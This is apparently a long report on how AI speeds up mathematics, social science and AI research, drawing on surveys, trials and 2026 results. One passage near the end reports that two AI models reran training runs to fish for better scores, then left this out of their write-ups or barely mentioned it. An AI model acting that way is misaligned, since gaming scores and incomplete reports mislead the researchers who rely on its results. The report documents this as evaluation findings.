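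Later that month, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the main working assumptions of theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts. According to the hypothesis, the number of steps grows exponentially with n for any method, but OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method for which it grows more slowly. Many other results had assumed the hypothesis, so researchers now have to find out which of them they can prove without it. Researchers were quicker to understand the refutation itself. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that people posted simpler proofs within days.

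In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that computer scientists had treated this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. The VP versus VNP problem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The permanent is a sum of products of the entries, and the determinant is the same sum with minus signs in front of half the products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table in about n³ steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of n.

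To measure the overall pace, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before the analysis appeared in early December, more than in the entire 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any one of those years was four. The recent rate was therefore at least 70 times the earlier average. Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs of general statements, but among the top 300 problems they made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

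A seventyfold increase is far above Duraisamy's tenfold limit for mathematics. For solving well-known problems, the share of the work that AI can speed up must have been nearer 99% than 90%. But such problems are a favorable measure for AI, because each has a precise statement and mathematicians have spent decades developing tools that might help. Only 68 of them remain, and at the same rate AI would solve those in little more than a year, though they are presumably harder.

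The less famous degree–diameter problem shows the same acceleration. It asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and every point can reach every other within a given number of steps. With three links and two steps, the answer is ten points. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of these limits. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to October 7, spread over 80 of the combinations, so more than half of the records had already been beaten by then. DeBardeleben cautions that the table's history is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused the surge. The table can change this fast only because a short program can check a record by measuring every distance in the network.

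### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Most proofs can't be checked so simply. An ordinary proof skips steps that the author expects readers to fill in. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every step has to be small enough for a computer to check. Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A startup called Axiom Math then translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages. It found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

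Lean replaces the part of refereeing spent looking for mistakes, which can take experts years when a proof is long. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument grew to more than 500 pages after corrections and was not formally checked until November 2026.

Someone still has to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Lean's conventions can differ from ordinary usage, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Sometimes the check is quick. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a specialist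 could compare it with the original in minutes. A theorem about unfamiliar objects takes longer because the specialist also has to check the definitions of those objects. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the October results had a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. The rest need human referees until OpenAI adds more formal proofs, as it has said it will. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

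A formal proof can also be impossible to read. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was working with Claude, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note and a Lean archive of 17 million lines. *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (DeepTech, 2026) reports that Lean users confirmed the code within days, but that people did not yet understand how the proof works.

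### Too few readers

Reading AI proofs now costs more than producing them. According to a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026), a big AI company was willing to spend $5 million to have mathematicians read AI-generated papers. theHigherGeometer calculates that this is about $7,000 a paper, or perhaps seven days of an expert's time. At that rate, reading the October release would cost over $13,000 for each family of results, more than the highest estimate of its computing cost.

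At seven days each, the 722 manuscripts would take about 20 years of one person's work. A profession with tens of thousands of members could easily handle that if any member could judge any paper, but usually only a few specialists can judge a difficult result, and they have other things to do. Poor writing makes the shortage worse. theHigherGeometer also quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

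Other mathematicians got more from their first reading. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found a favorite technique of his, and two papers built on it, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Specialists can learn something from an AI proof almost at once when it uses a method they know. OpenAI has also promised clearer papers in future releases, and AI can presumably help write them.

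The shortage of readers slows mathematics more if people have to understand a result before anyone can build on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, but adds that people could instead leave the understanding to AI as well. This has already begun, with one October paper relying on two other new results from the same release to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

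*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. If Thurston is right, expert labor still limits the field, because understanding can spread only as fast as people can learn. If theorems are the product, the limit is shifting to computing power and access to the best models. Counting solved problems can't settle the question, because the disagreement is about what mathematics is for.

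### Old questions and new ones

OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already posed, using methods that people had largely developed. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counts 9,399 human authors in the manuscripts' bibliographies. Like the mouse strains at Santa Cruz, this literature came from past expert labor that nobody could have bought quickly.

Fruitful open problems could become scarce, according to a passage on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, because they are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion." AI can generate endless new questions, but most true statements in mathematics interest no one. Picking out the few that matter takes research judgment, and the October release didn't test that judgment because the model didn't choose its own problems. DeBardeleben calls this scarcity "selection."

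### Young mathematicians

If AI solves the problems that would have taught young mathematicians research judgment, fewer of them may stay long enough to develop it. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Woodruff, 2026) presents a survey that three MIT graduate students planned for their own department, but which spread to almost 60 institutions in at least five countries. According to DeepTech, nearly 70% of the 268 graduate students and postdocs who answered said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. More than three-quarters expected to find it harder to get an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

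The survey probably overstates how many will leave. It spread informally, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and someone who feels less likely to stay may stay anyway. But almost everyone answered before the October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which are unlikely to have reassured them.

The Soviet episode suggests that the losses could last. The Americans who had competed most directly with the émigrés were still publishing less 10 to 15 years later, because few academics return to research after several years away. The émigrés filled academic posts, but AI would reduce the number of posts only if universities decided to cut them, and universities still need mathematicians to teach. If they keep hiring, the main risk is that talented students won't apply. Someone who gives up a doctorate in 2026 won't be among the specialists who can read and judge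 AI proofs in the 2030s.

Mathematics used to need almost no equipment, but it now depends on AI tools that a few companies control. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of young mathematicians pay for AI subscriptions themselves and that about 17% of the respondents pay $200 a month, often out of a modest stipend. Even these subscriptions didn't include the best tools, since OpenAI had not yet released the model behind its October results. More than half of those who use AI in their research don't like using it but fear falling behind in the competition to publish.

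### Fields without a proof checker

Tomašev and colleagues expect fields whose results a computer can verify to advance faster than others. A reliable checker separates good results from bad ones and lets a model test its own work before anyone else sees it. The results of 2026 support their prediction and also make mathematics a poor guide to what AI will do in other fields.

Sorting correct proofs from wrong ones matters most when a model fails often. If all 4,000 attempts in October had produced a plausible proof, 372 of them correct, and human referees had caught 95% of the wrong ones, the referees would still have accepted 181 wrong proofs, about a third of everything they accepted. This is a worst case, because a failed attempt can also end without a claimed proof. But fields without an equivalent of Lean have to rely on human referees, as do many tasks in alignment research, and making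 referees more accurate takes more expert time.

Most fields also lack mathematics' supply of precisely stated problems. A conjecture specifies exactly what would count as a solution, whereas a biologist often discovers the real question only after the first experiments. The seventyfold increase in solved problems is therefore not a reasonable forecast for biology, even for the parts of a project that are pure thinking. Faster mathematics will not quickly speed up other fields either. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects some of the ideas to have practical value eventually.

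The shortage of readers is more likely to appear in other fields. Mathematics had too few readers within weeks of the October release, even though they could take the correctness of a Lean-checked proof for granted. In a field where readers must also decide whether to trust the data and methods, each paper takes longer, so a much smaller increase in output would overwhelm them.

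## Quantitative social science, where analysis became cheap and review did not

Quantitative social scientists use statistics to study questions such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Like mathematicians, they need little equipment. Much of their data already exists in surveys, censuses and company records, so a paper mainly requires researchers' time. But they have no tool like Lean to confirm that a paper's data and assumptions support its conclusion.

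### Where the months go

A project needs a question and a dataset that the researcher might use to answer it. Public data may take an afternoon to download. Confidential data, such as individual tax records, can take months to get, because an agency has to approve the project and may allow access only on its own computers. The researcher then writes code to correct errors in the data, combine files, run the analysis, and repeat it under different assumptions to see whether the result holds. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, looked at several archives in political science and found that a typical project takes 500 to 2,500 lines of code.

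Many researchers post the finished draft online as a working paper and then submit it to a journal. The editor either rejects it immediately (a desk rejection) or sends it to referees. The *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, a fast journal, made a first decision within three months on 86% of the papers it received in 2021, according to the World Bank's Development Impact blog. Revising the paper, or submitting it to another journal after a rejection, can stretch the process to two years or more.

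Suppose a paper takes 30 months, including six for cleaning and analysis. Software that did those steps instantly would shorten the total by a fifth. The effect on output could be larger, because authors work on other papers while they wait. If cleaning and analysis took 40% of their working hours, removing that work would allow about 1.7 times as many papers, as long as the authors had enough questions worth studying.

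### Who uses coding agents

A chatbot can suggest code, but a coding agent can also run it, find the errors and correct them, as Brookings' *The train has left the station* explains. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Economics, political science and sociology each accounted for about a fifth of respondents, and management and psychology for most of the rest. While 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. By October, regular use in the study had risen to 40%.

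Respondents rated, on a ten-point scale, whether AI makes social scientists less or more productive at writing publishable papers. 88% answered above 5, and half answered 8 or higher. They were less sure that AI would make the social sciences better, and 70% gave that question a lower score. Anthropic recruited them by offering free accounts, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

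Researchers who already used agents had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. The difference in working papers may exist because energetic researchers adopt new tools sooner, and only a randomized trial could separate this explanation from the effect of the tools.

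### The randomized trial

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports the results of such a trial, and Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026) describes its design. The team set aside 248 researchers who already used agents. It randomly chose 400 of the remaining 960 to receive two months of a subscription worth about $200 that includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The other 560 formed the control group. About 80% of each group answered the last survey, six months after the start.

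| Difference from researchers without the free account | Given Claude Code at random | Already used agents |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers | +3.5% (submitted or posted) | +27% (posted) |
| Quality, as graded by AI | No clear difference | +0.28 standard deviations |

The 3.5% could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4% to a rise of 14.5%. The interval also includes a rise of 14%, so the trial does not show that papers increased less than projects did. Most papers that could appear within six months were already under way when the trial began, and a project started in April because of Claude Code might not reach a journal until 2027.

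Some people in the control group also used AI, so the trial did not compare AI with no AI. In the control group, 25% used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those with free accounts. The shares were 35% and 42% for analysis, and 28% and 39% for robustness checks. For each task, most people with free accounts did not use AI, so the effect on those who did may be well above the average.

Randomly assigned access produced much smaller gains than the early adopters' record suggests, so much of their lead probably comes from who they are, though longer practice with agents may also have helped. The project and paper counts are all self-reported. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used its own model as the grader, but a larger effect would have served its commercial interest better.

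The 400 accounts cost about $80,000, roughly what a university pays for one research assistant for a year. If these researchers mainly lacked assistants, such cheap help should eventually raise their output a lot. *Arin Dube Thread* (2026) summarizes the economist Arin Dube's argument that it won't, because AI can replace good research assistants but not good ideas, and a shortage of assistants was never what limited economics. This is most plausible for professors who already have assistants. A doctoral student or a professor at a poor university often has no money to hire one, so an agent could help them much as a small grant would. So far, though, researchers at top universities have been 40% more likely than others to use agents.

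### Counting submissions

In June 2026 there was little sign of a flood of economics papers. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, calculated how fast the number of new working papers was growing each year. His figures cover arXiv, a public server for drafts, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which accepts papers only from its own affiliates:

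| Working papers | 2022–24 | 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, arXiv | 14% | 19% |
| Statistics, arXiv | 9% | 14% |
| Machine learning, arXiv | 18% | 18% |
| NBER | 5% | 9% |

For economics on arXiv, the faster growth adds up to about 9% more papers after two years than the old rate would have produced. Submissions to the *American Economic Review* in 2025 were still below their 2018 peak. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, published in September, Goldsmith-Pinkham found AI writing in 25–50% of working papers and substantial growth in the latest counts, but a smaller increase in submissions to journals and conferences.

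The management journal *Organization Science* has had a harder time. In *More Versus Better*, its AI task force (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that the journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before. The task force ran the abstracts through an AI-writing detector and concluded that papers with AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the growth. AI writing increased most at business schools that had earlier changed what they published to suit an influential list of journals. Those schools seem to reward the number of papers, which gives their staff a reason to use AI to write more of them.

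The submissions also became harder to read, but the readability score behind that finding is a weak measure of research quality. The editors' decisions are better evidence, and they rejected almost all the heavily AI-written papers, many of them before review. However, the program can't detect AI in data analysis, so it would count a paper as human work if an AI agent analyzed the data and a person wrote the text. The *Organization Science* figures therefore show the effect of using AI for writing more than for analysis.

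Editors elsewhere are also rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers. In a set of journals not limited to social science, desk rejections grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions on submissions grew by 43%, according to *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026). The number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49 over the same period, which implies that acceptances grew by only about 17%.

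Referees have started to use AI as well. More than 30% of reviews at *Organization Science* contain some AI writing, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), and these reviews discuss theory more and data less. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) writes that three journals asked him within two months to review papers he judged largely or substantially AI-generated. The authors had disclosed this incompletely or not at all, and the editors told him they would not act on it.

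### How good the machine's work is

Agents are good at repeating a published analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which agents received the data and code behind 54 papers. Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got 78% of the papers right. Each paper had about four tasks, and one mistake was presumably enough to fail it.

*Read Paper, Write Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. Agents received the raw data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, but not the results, and had to write the analysis from scratch. They mostly succeeded. According to an article in *The Economist* quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), when the agents' numbers differed from the published ones, the agent and the original paper were at fault about equally often. With better models,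 a larger share of the errors were in the original papers.

Agents do much worse when they have to produce a whole paper. The University of Zurich's Project APE generates economics papers automatically. David Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner checked 1,000 of them with an AI verifier and found at least one severe error in 842. Refine, a company that verifies research, used several AI models and a human reviewer to check 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, and found a grave error in ten of them. The two checks used different methods, and the second covered papers that had already passed review, so the gap between AI and ordinary human drafts is probably smaller than the difference between these results.

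Weak ideas are harder to fix than errors. In another study described in the *Economist* article, APE papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas rather than their execution. This supports Dube's argument, because better programming doesn't supply research judgment.

### How more papers could mean less knowledge

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI can help individual scientists while harming science as a whole. They start from what they call the production–progress paradox, in which the number of papers has long grown exponentially without matching growth in scientific progress. If universities reward publishing, making papers easier to produce leads to more of them, and each takes up editors', referees' and readers' time. In their view, science rewards truth better than a market does but adjusts more slowly to a technological shock.

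Extra submissions could reduce the number of good papers that get reviewed. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 100 of them good, and its editor sends 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones to referees. The referees get 260 papers, including 80 good ones. Now add 1,000 weak papers. An equally accurate editor would select 460 papers, still including 80 good ones. If the referees still had time for only 260, and the editor picked those at random from the 460, about 45 good papers would get a review instead of 80. *The productivity shock coming to academic publishing* (2026) adds that tired editors also become less accurate, which would make the loss worse.

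Readers face the same problem after publication. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), an analysis of arXiv, found that output per author had risen since November 2022, mostly because teams of coauthors had grown. The papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. These counts are crude measures of knowledge, since a single good table can settle a question, but they give no evidence that each paper now contains more knowledge.

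AI may also draw researchers to the same questions. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* discusses a study by James Evans and coauthors in which scientists who used AI published more, were cited more and were promoted sooner, while AI-assisted research covered a narrower range of topics. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may be more likely both to adopt AI and to choose fashionable topics. But if AI does cause the narrowing, a field could learn less about topics outside that range even as it publishes more each year.

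Much of this is still a forecast for economics as a whole. A 9% increase in working papers is a nuisance, but journals can handle it. The harm is easier to see at *Organization Science*, where volunteers have to screen 42% more submissions.

### Whether review can become cheap too

The economist Scott Cunningham calculated the effect of a much larger increase in submissions. About 87 economics journals publish roughly 3,800 papers a year, according to a summary of his essay *Claude Code 27*. They collect about $6.2 million in submission fees, at an average of $112 each, which implies some 55,000 submissions and an acceptance rate of about 7%. If submissions rose fivefold and the journals published the same number of papers, the rate would fall to 1.4%.

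Joshua Gans, another economist, replied that the system would adjust. Cunningham agrees about the long run, according to a summary of *Claude Code 32*, but thinks editors can't wait for it. He proposes higher fees, with protection for junior researchers and those in developing countries, and wants authors to hand over their data and code when they submit instead of after acceptance. Some platforms are already rationing access. ArXiv has capped the number of papers one person may submit, as Frances Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*

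If authors did submit their code, agents could check it before referees saw the paper. The reproduction tests suggest that agents could do this well, and cheaply enough to check every submission. Journals could then return a paper without sending it to referees if its code didn't produce its tables. But a reproducible analysis can still answer the wrong question or wrongly assume that two groups were alike.

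AI is less reliable at finding such flaws. In an experiment on theory papers, also described in the *Economist* article, Alexis Akira Toda found that AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but did not reliably replace the human judgment needed to find one. AI reviewers can also create work for human referees. The Refine check flagged 4,158 issues in 100 papers, an average of about 42 per paper, although only ten papers had a grave error. A referee who spent five minutes on every flag would need three and a half hours per paper just to sort them.

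Journals could pay for more human reviewing, but current submission fees would not buy much. If half of all submissions go to two referees, journals need an average of one report per submission. At six hours per report, a $112 fee would pay the referee less than $19 an hour. Most referees now work unpaid as a service to the field, and many would not take on five times the work for that wage. Higher fees could pay them properly and would also discourage careless submissions, but the hours good economists spend refereeing would still come out of their own research.

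## AI capabilities research, where staff compete with computing power

Capabilities research, which improves what AI systems can do, uses large amounts of both expert labor and computing power, and a company can move money from one to the other. Testing a new way to train an AI model may take hundreds of specialized chips for a week, while an economist can rerun an analysis on a laptop in minutes. The speedup from cheap machine labor depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments.

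### From an idea to a better model

An improvement usually starts as an idea, such as a different way of rewarding a model for correct answers. A researcher writes code to try it on a small model, which may take a few chips and a few hours. If the idea helps, the team tests it on larger models, since methods that work at one scale sometimes fail at another. The best ideas go into a core training run, which produces the company's next main model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that researchers also have to write tests of the model's performance, build infrastructure for large experiments, and catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training. A failure at any step can delay the others.

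In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries, $1 billion on computing for research, and $3 billion on computing for training its models, according to the news site The Information. Salaries were therefore 41% of its spending on staff and experiments, close to the 44% at American universities, but only 15% when training is included. The share has presumably fallen since, because AI companies have added chips faster than people.

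Some computing power now runs AI agents that do research work. By August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and those in the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. A chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so using agents for labor leaves less computing power for experiments.

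### What researchers say limits them

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States, conducted in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute.

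Those ratings don't show which input was scarce, since skill matters in any research. A better measure is what respondents said they would buy first if their project's budget doubled. About half (52%) would have hired researchers, programmers or engineers, while a fifth would have bought compute and a similar share would have collected or cleaned data. However, two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities. The respondents who already used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough, and they most resemble today's staff at leading AI companies.

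Researchers from those companies named compute as the main limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five of them. They imagined that their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies who thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labor, while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate. Most expected the time needed for experiments to become the main constraint, and one said that researchers already had to wait for chips to run experiments. They guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster.

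That range covers very different views of how well labor can replace compute. In the production function from the first section, with equal weights on labor and compute, a twofold speedup implies a σ of about 0.5, and a twentyfold speedup implies about 0.93.

The interviewees expected the gains to vary with the type of work. Small experiments take mostly coding time, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But they can mislead. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not help the much smaller GPT-2. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose, takes little compute, and one researcher thought it was limited by talent instead. The interviewees disagreed most about choosing experiments. One thought people were already good at it, while another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest,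 in which case better research judgment could save a lot of compute. Forethought found all five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

### Estimating σ from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending decisions instead of opinions. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that can easily replace people with chips should respond to such a change by buying much more compute per employee. If it minimizes its costs, then

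ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is the compute an AI lab uses for experiments, L is its staff, w is their pay, and r is the price of a unit of compute. σ is the slope of the line relating the two logarithms.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labor and compute are strong substitutes. At that value, if the price of compute halved relative to researchers' pay, a laboratory would use six times as much compute per researcher.

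They then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than on the total amount of computing power. Those models have grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than researchers' pay, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Laboratories nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that researchers cannot easily replace experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

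Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a laboratory divides its compute between experiments and training, OpenAI's ratio of 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments each laboratory can run is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has better data, but adding the size of training runs changed σ more than it should have if the equation were right. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job postings and salary websites.

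The method also assumes that laboratories can hire as many researchers as they want at the going wage. If talented researchers became harder to find while chips were still for sale, laboratories would have bought chips because they couldn't hire, and it would look as if chips could easily replace researchers. A shortage of chips would bias the estimate the other way.

### Whether compute would stop an acceleration

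The value of σ matters because AI research can feed on itself. Better AI can do more research, which produces still better AI. A software intelligence explosion would be a rapid version of this process that relied on better algorithms alone, without more chips. Whitfill and Wu describe the rate of improvement as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and F is research effort, which combines labor and compute. The exponent φ reflects whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and θ sets the scale. If σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, F has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers are added. Explosive growth then requires φ to be above 1, but human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above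 1, explosive growth only requires the sum of φ and λ to be above 1.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, thinks limited compute could stop such an explosion early. It had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that a σ this low would end the process before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson disagrees in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table shows how much σ matters under his assumptions of fixed compute and equal weights. The middle column applies his formula to a hundredfold increase in labor.

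| σ | Speedup with 100 times the labor | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 (close to Epoch AI's figure) | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |

Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, its exact value makes little difference at first, so compute would probably limit an explosion only in its later stages.

One of his reasons is that manufacturing data measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. He also notes that estimates of σ usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while AI could multiply labor by thousands. This is a good reason to distrust Epoch AI's figure,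 but it doesn't imply that the true figure is higher.

Davidson's best argument is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a laboratory's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments the world can run near the size of the largest models has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips. Davidson sees no sign that progress in algorithms slowed over that time, which is evidence against the objection that only these large experiments count. The laboratories also hired many more researchers in those years, but if the extra people made up for the missing experiments, labor was still replacing compute.

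Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. This is mostly intuition, and the Forethought interviews included guesses as low as twofold. He gives only a 10–40% chance that better algorithms could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, without new hardware.

Both sides assume AI that can do everything a human researcher does. Until such AI exists, the tasks AI can't do may matter more than chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, and distinguishes progress that makes AI labor cheaper from progress that reduces the number of tasks only humans can do.

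### Agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. The figure measures running time, so a day an agent spends on the wrong approach counts in full. High-level planning still accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

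OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Its computing power had grown too, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

A security restriction gave a better indication of how scarce compute is. In August, OpenAI limited where staff could work with Astra, its newest model. The number of chips allocated to experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI evidently had plenty of other experiments to run. As with telescope proposals, though, they may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

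Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the latest model, Mythos Preview, as they would have without AI.

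Anthropic considers both numbers too high as measures of productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and people may have answered the poll without much thought. Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, and the engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The extra code has made human review a bottleneck, much as extra papers have at journals. Software can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

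Anthropic also tested research judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

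### Two tests of complete projects

AI agents have done well when they can measure their progress with a score, including in an alignment experiment at Anthropic. They have done much worse when asked to complete a research project on their own.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method. Each model had a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

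Fable 5 and Sol also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Experts therefore had to spend time checking every result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have learned the human method from their training data but still did not match it. The test used only one method, so it can't show how often agents would succeed at easier inventions.

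The other test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for Claude Opus 4.8, and additional money for chips. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

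The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and then treated weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. A rerun of one project with a different model and different software produced nearly all the same failures. However, two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were grading AI work on questions they had answered themselves.

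These results fit a pattern described by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Agents outperform people on small budgets, but additional spending on agents brings smaller gains, so people do better on large budgets. In these tests, the agents lacked research judgment. An AI company that runs thousands of agents still needs experts to choose their projects and decide which results to believe.

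### From eight times the code to a research speedup

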